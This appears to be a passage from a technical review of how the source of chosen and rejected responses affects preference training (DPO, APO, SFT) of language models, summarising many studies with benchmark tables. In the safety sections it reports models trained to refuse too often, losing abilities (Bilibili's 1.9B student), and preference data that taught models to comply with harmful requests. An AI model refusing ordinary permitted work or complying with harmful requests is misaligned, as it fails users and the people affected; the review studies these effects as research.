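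Ranking a student's own samples avoids much of this waste. If the student in the example writes four independent answers per prompt, 86% of prompts will produce at least one refusal and one compliant answer. The share would be lower in practice, because some prompts almost always lead to refusals and others almost never do. A reward model that scores refusals higher can then be used to form pairs that differ in safety but come entirely from the student. Wang and colleagues also describe a variant in which the reward model ranks GPT-4o's answer against the student's. This would correct pairs in which the student's answer was better, but the two answers would still differ in style.

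The human-labelled pairs suggest that the confound can't be the full explanation. People chose between responses from other models, so the label did not depend on which model wrote the response, and the student's refusals were never rejected by default. Yet training on these pairs also led to higher attack success rates than training on the student's own answers. Unfamiliar wording may be one reason, and another may be that people sometimes preferred the more helpful of two harmful responses.

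Training on a student model's own answers can also fail. It did in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, where most preference pairs consisted of two refusals. Wang and colleagues paired the best and worst of several samples, which makes a pair more likely to contrast a refusal with a compliant answer.

There is direct evidence that the content of preference data can teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Ai2 reports that preference training improved Olmo's general capabilities but made it more likely to comply with such requests. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, traced part of the increase to pairs in which the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a similar change in the older OLMo 2 7B. Removing the pairs its method flagged and retraining the model significantly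 reduced the harmful behaviour.

Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO. Using only the preference data, they could predict how values would change, with a rank correlation of 0.74. In these cases the harm came at least partly from the content of the chosen responses, so drawing responses from a more varied set of authors would not necessarily have prevented it.

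### Refusals in the student's own words

The chosen and rejected responses can have the same author if the student writes its own refusals. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video platform Bilibili trained a student with 1.9 billion parameters. The developers first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses and the student's ordinary answers as the rejected ones. The student was unlikely to generate the human refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. The developers then instructed the student to refuse and used those refusals instead, which avoided these side effects. The report gives no figures for the comparison.

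Bilibili's training produced too many refusals, while Wang and colleagues' produced too few. One likely reason is that all of Bilibili's chosen responses were refusals, so the difference in source coincided with the behaviour the developers wanted to teach, and the student learned to refuse too broadly. GPT-4o's answers to SafeRLHF prompts, by contrast, probably included both refusals and helpful replies to milder questions. A student could learn their helpful tone without learning when GPT-4o would refuse.

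Results from SFT also suggest that a teacher's answers can teach safety when there is no rejected response. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *ThinkSafe* that distillation from an outside teacher can restore safety in reasoning models, though it may harm their reasoning. If outside answers can restore safety under SFT, Wang and colleagues' result is better evidence against one way of building preference pairs than against learning safety from a stronger model. As an alternative to an outside teacher, Lee, Park and colleagues prompt the student to refuse, filter its responses with a safety classifier and fine-tune it on those that pass. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that training on the student's own text gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on a teacher's.

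Self-written pairs are not sufficient, however. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts at safety DPO on a Brazilian Portuguese model with about one billion parameters. One used pairs from an outside dataset, and another used pairs the model had generated itself. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. The developers blame a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply, and warn that training metrics can look perfect while behaviour stays the same.

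Some developers now use the stronger model only as a judge. For the safety data in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the student wrote four responses to each prompt, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b rated their safety from 1 to 5. The developers kept a prompt only if the best response scored at least 4 and at least one point more than the worst. Because the student wrote all the responses, authorship no longer indicates which response is preferred. The filter also excludes prompts for which the student wrote nothing safe, but the best and worst responses may still both be refusals, with scores only one point apart.

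## A stronger model's own answer against its revision of the student's answer

A stronger model can also revise the student's answer, with the revision used as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. The stronger model still supplies every chosen response, as GPT-4o did in the safety pairs, but much of the text is the student's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with using the stronger model's own answer as the chosen response. The student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the stronger model was GPT-4-turbo. Both are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

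### Four datasets from the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues drew 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four datasets of 29,000 to 32,000 pairs. In two of them, the rejected response was always the student's answer, and the chosen response was either GPT-4-turbo's own answer to the prompt (Stronger Preferred) or its light revision of the student's answer (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions, or CLAIR). For the third, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers by the student. The fourth reused answers by other models, along with their ratings, from UltraFeedback. About 80% of the chosen answers in this dataset were by models weaker than the student.

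The revision prompt asked GPT-4-turbo to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging with as few changes as possible, and to copy everything else. In one case, the user gave a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asked how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" was as an example. The student counted two Paris restaurants in one paragraph and three in the next, and ended by asking the user for a rating. GPT-4-turbo kept the outline and the verdict, corrected the count and named the three restaurants. Although the revision was light, it also changed the tone by dropping the closing question and adding praise of Paris as a culinary capital.

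The researchers measured the similarity of the two responses in a pair by dividing the number of distinct tokens found in both by the number found in either. The overlap was 43% for revisions and 24% for the teacher's own answers. It was 39% for the student's judged samples and 18% for those of other models.

### Two objectives that set a direction

DPO leaves open whether the chosen response becomes more or less probable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the right direction depends on the student. If it already writes better answers than the chosen ones, making those more probable will harm it. They therefore propose Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which has two main variants:

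$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\Delta_c) + \sigma(\beta\Delta_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\beta\Delta_c) - \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big).$$

APO-zero raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a separate weight for each. Unlike in DPO, a collapse in the rejected response's probability therefore doesn't weaken the upward push on the chosen one.

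APO-down lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, and lowers the rejected one more. At the start of training, its two terms push the chosen response in opposite directions with equal weight, so only the rejected response's probability falls. Once βΔ_r has fallen to −2, the upward push on the chosen response has a weight of 0.10 while the downward push still has a weight of 0.25, so the chosen response's probability begins to fall too.

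### The scores

Each run lasted 18 epochs, and the researchers tested the model after every one. Their main benchmark was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, in two versions from June and August 2024. The student began at 41.5% on the June version, about 17 points behind GPT-4-turbo. The table gives changes in percentage points for the best epoch and for the average over all epochs. AlpacaEval uses a model to compare answers with those of a baseline and corrects the scores for length. The last column gives the change in answer length, in characters.

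| Chosen response | Objective | June, best / mean | August, best / mean | AlpacaEval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own answer | DPO | −5.00 / −6.94 | −3.10 / −4.40 | −2.89 | +597 |
| Teacher's own answer | SFT | +2.45 / +0.49 | +5.05 / +2.73 | +6.99 | +1,883 |
| Teacher's own answer | APO-zero | −1.70 / −2.72 | −4.85 / −12.02 | +0.89 | +243 |
| Teacher's revision | DPO | +0.55 / −1.68 | +5.05 / +2.77 | +2.65 | +966 |
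| Teacher's revision | SFT | +0.65 / −0.91 | +2.70 / +0.92 | −0.47 | +6,108 |
| Teacher's revision | APO-zero | +7.65 / +2.93 | +5.95 / +4.39 | +5.08 | +520 |
| Student's sample, judged | DPO | +4.00 / +0.56 | +5.20 / +2.71 | +4.98 | +341 |
| Student's sample, judged | APO-zero | +4.65 / +0.02 | +5.35 / +2.19 | +5.51 | +484 |
| Other models' answers, judged | DPO | +1.10 / −0.74 | +4.30 / +2.85 | +2.94 | −158 |
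| Other models' answers, judged | APO-down | +2.70 / +0.64 | +4.80 / +3.52 | +2.40 | −203 |

DPO on the teacher's own answers made the student worse on every measure. Training on the revisions with APO-zero gave the best result on both versions of MixEval-Hard. Comparing the best epochs, it beat training on the student's own judged samples by 3.0 points on the June version and 0.6 on the August version. DPO on the revisions trailed DPO on the judged samples by 3.5 points on the June version but did about as well on the August version.

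The APO variant mattered as predicted when the quality gap was clear. APO-down was the best objective for answers from other models, most of which were weaker than the student. On revisions, it lost 1.05 points even at its best epoch in June.

The methods rank differently on AlpacaEval. The largest gain, 7.63, came from training on the student's judged samples with APO-down, and SFT on the teacher's own answers came second. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues doubt the SFT result because the model's answers had grown by almost 1,900 characters. If a model nearly always writes more than the baseline, it produces too few short answers to estimate how it would do at equal length.

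Some of the published figures may be misprints. The June results for SFT are identical for revisions and for the student's judged samples, including the standard deviation. On the teacher's own answers, APO-down did far worse than APO-zero in June and far better in August, possibly because two rows were swapped.

### What the comparison isolates

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain the gain from revisions by arguing that a contrastive objective exploits any difference between the two responses. A revision differs from the student's answer mostly in ways that improve it, while an answer the stronger model writes from scratch also differs in many irrelevant ways. The comparison only partly supports this explanation, because a revision is also closer to what the student would write, and the gain might come from that familiarity instead of the cleaner contrast.

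The SFT results help separate these explanations. SFT uses no rejected response, and with it the teacher's own answers did better than the revisions, by 1.8 points in June and 2.4 in August at the best epochs. If unfamiliar wording were the main obstacle, the revisions should have done better under SFT too. The student could evidently learn from GPT-4-turbo's answers, and the harm appeared when training paired them with the student's own answers as the rejected responses. Wang and colleagues' safety results suggested the same about GPT-4o's answers.

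Token overlap doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Judge-labelled answers from other models overlapped least, yet DPO on them did 6.1 points better in June than DPO on the teacher's own answers. With a judge assigning the labels, authorship didn't reveal which response was chosen, whereas it does when one model writes every chosen response. GPT-4-turbo also contributed to every chosen response among the revisions, but it copied much of the student's text, which left fewer signs of its authorship.

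Eighteen epochs is far longer than most DPO runs, but overtraining can't explain why the teacher's own answers failed, since even the best of the 18 checkpoints had lost 5.0 points in June. The long runs do inflate the gains, because choosing the best of 18 scores on the test itself favours lucky ones, and a single score on 988 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The averages are more reliable, and in both versions the average for revisions with APO-zero is 1.3 points higher than the average for the best objective on the student's judged samples.

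More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions on which the student's score rose from 34% to 49%. Revised answers to unrelated prompts can hardly have taught the student that many facts, so it more likely became better at stating facts it already knew. Its score on MMLU fell from 44% to 39%.

The researchers also cut every response at 512 tokens. This would remove any correction that came after that point, and longer answers would lose their endings and end markers. The missing end markers may be one reason the SFT runs on some datasets led to such long answers. The experiment used one student, one teacher and one run per condition, so the size of the advantage is uncertain even if its direction is right.

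### Why DPO may gain little from revisions

A revision and its original have the same tokens in the same context up to the first edit, so the contributions of those tokens to the DPO gradient cancel exactly. The texts remain similar after that edit, and Razin and colleagues found that likelihood displacement was strongest when the two responses in a pair were similar. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that, on held-out pairs, DPO first behaved like APO-zero, with relatively high values of Δ for both responses, and later like APO-down.

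Other developers have had the same problem. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, recommends DPO-Positive, a variant that penalizes any fall in the chosen response's probability below its starting value, and notes that it helps most when the two responses differ by few edits. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) builds pairs from successive versions of a program during debugging. Most tokens in the two versions are identical, which can obscure the change that fixed the bug, so the method masks part of the rejected program to focus training on the tokens that matter.

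D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that the likelihood curves for revisions and for the teacher's own answers looked very similar, although the benchmark scores went in opposite directions. One could not have told from the curves alone which dataset was better. Even after training on revisions, the model still gave the rejected originals a higher probability than the revised versions.

### Later tests of small differences

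Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested the same idea without revisions. They paired answers from Gemma-2-9B and the weaker Mistral-7B to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. When they always chose Gemma's answer as the preferred one, Llama-3.2-1B's length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 14.2 to 10.3. When a reward model labelled the same pairs, the score rose to 20.0. Gemma's habits included using more emojis, which the trained student copied.

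Huang and Goyal then scored every possible pair by its difference in reward divided by the sum of its edit distance and its gap in log-probability under the student. Choosing the highest-scoring pairs from several samples per prompt improved results in most comparisons. For Llama-3.2-1B, the result rose from 22.8 to 24.8 on its own samples. But when they left out the reward and picked the closest pairs, which may not contain an improvement, Llama-2-7B reached only 14.8, compared with 22.4 for the full method.

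In November 2026, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues tested actual corrections, though without preference pairs, in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*. They taught the student, Qwen3-32B, to obey instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in a given language or without commas. An editor, either a script or GPT-5, found the first violation in the student's text and replaced as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The student then continued from the edit until it broke the instruction again. The table shows how often each trained model obeyed, and its accuracy on 400 olympiad-level maths problems without such instructions.

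| Training text | Obeyed instruction | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 61% |
| Complete GPT-5 responses | 92% | 43% |
| Student's edited text, all tokens | 40% | 61% |
| Edited tokens only, fixed data | 87% | 57% |
| Edited tokens only, new edits during training | 97% | 59% |

Training on complete GPT-5 responses taught the student the behaviour but lowered its mathematics score by 18 points. Training on the full text of its own edited responses preserved the score but taught the behaviour much less well, presumably because the few corrected tokens had little influence among thousands of others. Training on the edits alone taught the behaviour and preserved the score. Yakovleva and colleagues describe how to turn an edit into a preference pair for DPO but did not test this. The behaviour they taught was also a formatting rule, which requires no new knowledge to follow.

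### Supervised fine-tuning before DPO

Developers can also narrow the gap between the student and the chosen response by training the student first. In its guide, OpenAI recommends SFT on some of the preferred responses before DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had made a similar recommendation for cases where the preference data came from a model that was unavailable. OpenAI says this step can improve results significantly but gives no figures. It is now winding down the fine-tuning service that the guide describes.

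Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, tested the advice on Qwen3-VL-30B, which takes images as input, using preference data that other researchers had built for the InternVL models. Plain DPO converged slowly. SFT on the chosen responses followed by DPO reached the lowest loss and ranked the training pairs most accurately. However, the only evidence is training curves, and Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o pairs were also easy to fit.

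The order of steps also creates a new mismatch if the rejected responses came from the student before SFT. The fine-tuned student may no longer write anything like them, and lowering the probability of text that is already improbable causes squeezing. Sampling new rejected responses after SFT would avoid this.

### Hints and openings

Another approach has the student write the better answer with help. In *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, Zhao and Li (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5, which describes images, on 4,000 examples. GPT-4V compared the student's description with a reference answer and wrote a short hint about the main error, such as a suggestion to look again at an object's colour. The student then answered again with the hint in its prompt. The new answer became the chosen response and the old one the rejected response. Training left out the hint so that the student would learn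 to do without it.

For the 7-billion-parameter student, the share of descriptions with invented content fell from 34.7% to 10.5%. The share was 16.1% when the reference answer was used as the chosen response, and 14.5% when the student made its own pairs without hints. So the hints account for about 4 points of the 24-point improvement. Hints from an 8-billion-parameter model worked almost as well as hints from GPT-4V, giving a share of 11.0%. The method also includes a term that directly raises the probability of the reference answer, so the student did not learn only from its own text.

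Zhao and Li say reference answers fail because the ratio of new to old probability collapses for text the student wouldn't write. Their explanation is wrong for the same reason as Zhang and colleagues' argument about vanishing gradients. A more likely advantage of hints is that the student can check them against the image, which it couldn't do with a hint about a fact it has never learned.

The teacher can also write only the opening of an answer. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the first few tokens and the student writes the rest. The paper reports that even a very short opening can raise the reward of the finished answer.

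### Expert speech as the chosen response

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, October 2026) shows how much the results of preference training depend on what the expert's output is like after conversion into a form the student can produce. The study trained two models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, that generate speech as a sequence of tokens. The chosen response was either a human recording or speech from a stronger synthesizer, Qwen3-TTS, and the rejected response was the student's own speech. The table gives the word error rate, which is the percentage of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, and, in brackets, the change in the expert speech's log-probability in nats per token.

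| Student | Expert | Before | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | Recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 (−0.35) | 3.73 (+0.08) |
| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 | 3.27 (−0.32) | 3.32 (+0.15) |
| GPT-SoVITS | Recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 (−0.69) | 11.78 (+0.14) |
| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 | 7.54 (−0.03) | 6.73 (+0.24) |

DPO with human recordings made both students' speech less intelligible, while DPO with synthetic speech made it more intelligible. One reason is that training first converts the expert's speech into the student's own tokens, which can lose much of what makes the speech good. For CosyVoice, the human recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility in this conversion, but the synthetic speech kept its advantage, with an error rate of 2.9% compared with 4.2% for the student's output.

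The bracketed figures also show that a change in the chosen response's likelihood is a poor predictor of whether the model improves. CosyVoice improved with synthetic speech even though DPO made that speech less probable, and GPT-SoVITS got worse with recordings even though APO-zero made them more probable. APO-zero was steadier than DPO for CosyVoice. When Vu and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01 with recordings as the chosen responses, the error rate stayed at about 3.8% with APO-zero but rose to 29.8% with DPO.

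They also adapted the idea of an expert opening by training students first on speech that the expert began and the student finished, and then on complete expert speech paired with newly sampled rejected responses. With recordings and DPO, this lowered GPT-SoVITS's error rate from 18.12% to its original 9.50% and CosyVoice's from 4.59% to 4.26%, which was still worse than before training. With synthetic speech and DPO, it raised CosyVoice's error rate from 3.27% to 4.27%, cancelling the earlier gain. In that run, the damage occurred in the second phase, when the rejected responses were sampled from a student that had already improved.

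## Better and weaker chosen responses for the same model, Tülu 3 8B

Two studies from 2025 trained Tülu 3 8B on preference pairs and reached nearly opposite conclusions about how good the chosen responses need to be. Pan and colleagues found that the result depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. Geng, Ivison and colleagues argued in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that chosen responses no better than the model's own are enough, as long as the rejected ones are clearly worse.

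Both studies started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Ai2 made by supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Ai2 itself then trained the model with DPO on the Tülu 3 preference data. To build this data, models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct answered about 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scored the answers, and Ai2 paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues estimate that the scoring alone cost about $10,000.

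### Five tiers of responses

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A 27-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, which the researchers labelled best, high, medium, low and worst. They ran DPO with different combinations of these tiers and averaged each result over three runs. In the table, the gap is the difference in average reward between chosen and rejected responses. The last column is the mean score on four other benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

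| Chosen | Rejected | Gap | AlpacaEval | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |

Replacing a low-tier chosen response with the best one, while keeping the worst response as the rejected one, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 10.7 points. Replacing a high-tier rejected response with the worst one, while keeping the best response as the chosen one, raised it by only 2.9 points, although this replacement changed the reward more. The pattern was the same with a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, where the gains were 5.7 and 1.3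 points.

On the other four benchmarks, the two changes mattered about equally. Better chosen responses added 2.9 points and worse rejected ones added about 2. Pairing high-tier chosen responses with the worst rejected ones even worked better than pairing the best chosen responses with high-tier rejected ones. The chosen response therefore mattered more mainly on AlpacaEval, where the judge model may favour some of the same stylistic features as the reward model that defined the tiers.

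The low tier's responses ranked fourth out of five, yet training the model to prefer them to the worst ones doubled its AlpacaEval score. This gain was more than half as large as the best tier's.

### Quality and gap

When the rejected response stays the same, a better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two. To separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap, Pan and colleagues built six datasets from UltraFeedback responses.

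| Average reward of chosen | Gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Datasets with the same average reward in the first column contain the same chosen responses. Widening the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses added only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. But with the gap held at about 3.5, raising the reward of the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points. Widening the gap changed no score on MMLU, IFEval or GSM8K by more than a point.

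Pan and colleagues explain this through the optimum of the DPO loss, which depends on the ratio of the chosen-response distribution to the rejected-response distribution. If a response is rare among the chosen ones, this ratio is small anyway, so exactly how common the response is among the rejected ones matters little. Once the two distributions differ clearly, making the rejected responses even worse changes little.

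They also tested adding the student's own text. For a tenth of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and kept the one with the highest reward. If it scored higher than the chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise it replaced the rejected response. With pairs of best over low responses, this raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, while TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing a fifth of the pairs did no better.

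With worse chosen responses, the same procedure raised the AlpacaEval score only from 25.8 to 27.7. Even that gain is uncertain, because the published table gives this dataset the average reward of the medium tier but the benchmark scores of the low tier. Pan and colleagues conclude that a student's own responses can add to good data but can't make up for bad data. The procedure doesn't isolate the benefit of on-policy text, because the swap also made the chosen responses better whenever the student's best sample outscored them.

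### When DPO amounts to SFT

Pan and colleagues prove that DPO comes close to SFT when the chosen responses stay fixed and the student keeps generating new rejected ones. Their proof starts from the weight σ(−m) in the DPO gradient, which is approximately 1/2 − m/4 when the margin m is small.

The constant part, 1/2, leaves only the SFT gradient on the chosen responses, since the student's own rejected samples cancel out on average. The part with m contains Δ_r, whose average over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence from the reference model, so this part acts as a penalty on drift. Together they give

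$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big).$$

To test this, the researchers compared the two methods on the best-tier responses. On UltraFeedback, DPO with fresh rejected responses scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, and SFT 35.8. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. Results on the other benchmarks differed by less than a point.

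The tier experiment limits what can be concluded from this. DPO with the same best-tier UltraFeedback responses as chosen and the fixed worst responses as rejected averaged 71.2 on the four other benchmarks, compared with 68.1 for SFT and 68.6 for DPO with fresh rejected responses. So the student learned something from other models' bad responses that it did not learn from imitation alone.

The result also requires rejected responses that were sampled recently from the student. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues sampled the student's answers once and reused them for 18 epochs. In that setup, SFT on GPT-4-turbo's answers improved the student, while DPO made it worse. As training changes the student, its old answers stop being representative of what it writes, and their gradients no longer cancel.

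### A 3B model preferred over a 1.5B model

Geng and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts and starting model but replaced all the responses. In their most successful version, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen response and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct every rejected one, and no judge checked the pairs. The table compares the two Qwen models' scores with the student's. The average covers eleven benchmarks, including PopQA, a set of factual questions.

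| Model | Average | MATH | IFEval | PopQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B (rejected responses) | 45.8 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 3B (chosen responses) | 57.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 15.7 | 17.8 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 31.2 | 71.3 | 29.6 | 12.2 |
| After DPO on the Qwen pairs | 63.4 | 42.6 | 78.6 | 31.7 | 36.1 |
| After DPO on the Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 80.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 |

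The Qwen pairs matched data from much stronger sources, though the 0.4-point difference in the average is too small to show that the Qwen pairs are better. GPT-4o rated their chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data.

The 3B model equals the student only on average, though. Its MATH score is twice the student's, so the student may have improved at maths because its teacher was better at it. IFEval is a cleaner case because the 3B model scores 7 points lower than the student on it, and the student still gained 7 points. On GSM8K, the student started within two points of the teacher and finished almost six points above it.

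The method also worked with responses from weaker models. When Qwen 1.5B wrote the chosen responses and a 0.5B model wrote the rejected ones, the student's average rose to 59.3, although the 1.5B model's own average is 11.4 points below the student's starting score. Using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the chosen responses and its 1B version for the rejected ones raised the student's average to 61.1.

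A preference for longer answers can't explain these gains, because the chosen responses in the main dataset were shorter, averaging 709 tokens compared with 777 for the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. They read pairs from the dataset and found no single difference common to all of them. In some pairs only the 3B model had the right answer, in others it gave more detail, and in others it reasoned step by step where the 1.5B model stated only a result.

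Model size was a good substitute for a judge here. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead of ranking by model size gave an average of 62.9. The pairs also improved a different model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 after training on the preference data that Ai2 had built for it.

### Learning the direction of a difference

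To show how a student can surpass its chosen responses, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with a fixed number of bold headings.

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both with 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the student towards the number of headings in the examples. DPO trained it to produce more headings, and it ended up turning almost every word into one. The experiment shows that a student can go beyond both responses in a pair, and that nothing in the loss limits how far it goes.

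Ordinary answers showed the same pattern on a far smaller scale. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. In another test, the researchers removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as the 8B model or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses reduced the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

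A simple mathematical model explains why the difference between two weak teachers can be useful. Each question is a vector x of d random numbers, and the answer is yes if the inner product of x and a hidden vector θ* is positive, and no otherwise. The student and the two teachers answer by the same rule, each using its own vector in place of θ*. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and θ*, and is 50% when that angle is 90 degrees.

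Training raises the probability of the better teacher's answer and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel, so the student learns only from questions on which they differ. Averaged over all questions, training moves the student's vector in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

where θ_c is the better teacher's vector and θ_r the weaker teacher's. Suppose the teachers are right 45% and 40% of the time, so both do worse than guessing. Scaled to length one, their vectors have components of −0.16 and −0.31 along θ*. Both point away from the truth, but the difference between them has a component of +0.15 and points towards it.

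The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which could reinforce the student's own. This rarely happens when there are many dimensions, because randomly drawn errors are then almost unrelated. In an example by Geng and colleagues, the student is right 80% of the time, and the two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. At least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

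But the improvement may be tiny. If the errors in this example are completely unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, then falls towards 57% with further training, below either teacher's accuracy. The argument explains why weak pairs can help, but it doesn't account for the much larger gains in language models.

Real teachers' errors aren't random either, because two models can differ consistently in style. Curci and colleagues trained six students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Half of the students got worse, and the others stayed level or gained much less than they did from judged responses from many models.

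Length may explain some of the contrast with the Tülu results. The chosen response was longer in 82% of these Qwen3 pairs, but shorter on average in the Qwen 2.5 pairs. However, OLMo-2 pairs without a length difference gave poor results too. Curci and colleagues did not train Tülu-3-8B-SFT or use the Qwen 2.5 pairs, so it is unclear whether the contrast comes from the teachers or the students.

### Twenty-one pairs of teachers

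Geng and colleagues studied the size of the difference between chosen and rejected responses using seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses from each of the 21 possible pairs of models, always preferring the larger model's response. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses by each Qwen model on a scale from 1 to 5.

The student's average score rose as the difference in rating between the two models grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fit the same curve, although Ai2 built them differently. The main exception was the pair whose chosen responses came from the 1.5B model, the only source of chosen responses much weaker than the student. That pair helped the student less than its difference in rating would suggest.

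The researchers then compared the best result for each model that wrote chosen responses. Stronger writers helped up to about the student's own level, which the 3B model had already reached. Beyond that, the gains were small. This comparison favours the larger writers, because the 72B model wrote the chosen responses in six pairs and the 1.5B model in only one, so the true advantage of a stronger writer may be even smaller.

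SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and stronger models' responses helped more. Even SFT on the 72B model's responses gave a smaller gain than DPO with the 3B model's responses as the chosen ones. The student had already been trained with SFT on human and GPT-4o answers, so it probably had less to gain from further SFT.

Two of the 21 pairs made the student worse than before training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during training, a case of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than what the student writes, lowering their probability trains it away from good behaviour. The two models in each pair were also close in quality, so their responses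 may have been similar enough to make displacement more likely. The same 72B responses were useful when the rejected ones came from much weaker models.

### Where the two studies agree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measures quality. Pan and colleagues rank responses by reward and don't report how the student's own responses score. Many UltraFeedback responses come from older models, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the chosen ones came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is similar in size to Tülu 3 8B. If the lower tiers are below the student's level, Geng and colleagues would expect the large gain from improving them.

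In Pan and colleagues' own results, the benefit of better chosen responses may also level off. Three datasets across their two experiments have a similar gap, about 3.4, but their chosen responses differ widely in quality. When the average reward of the chosen responses rose from −5.15 to −2.98, the AlpacaEval score rose from 24.3 to 33.0. A further rise of almost the same size, to −0.93, increased the score only to 34.2. The comparison is rough because the responses came from partly different models.

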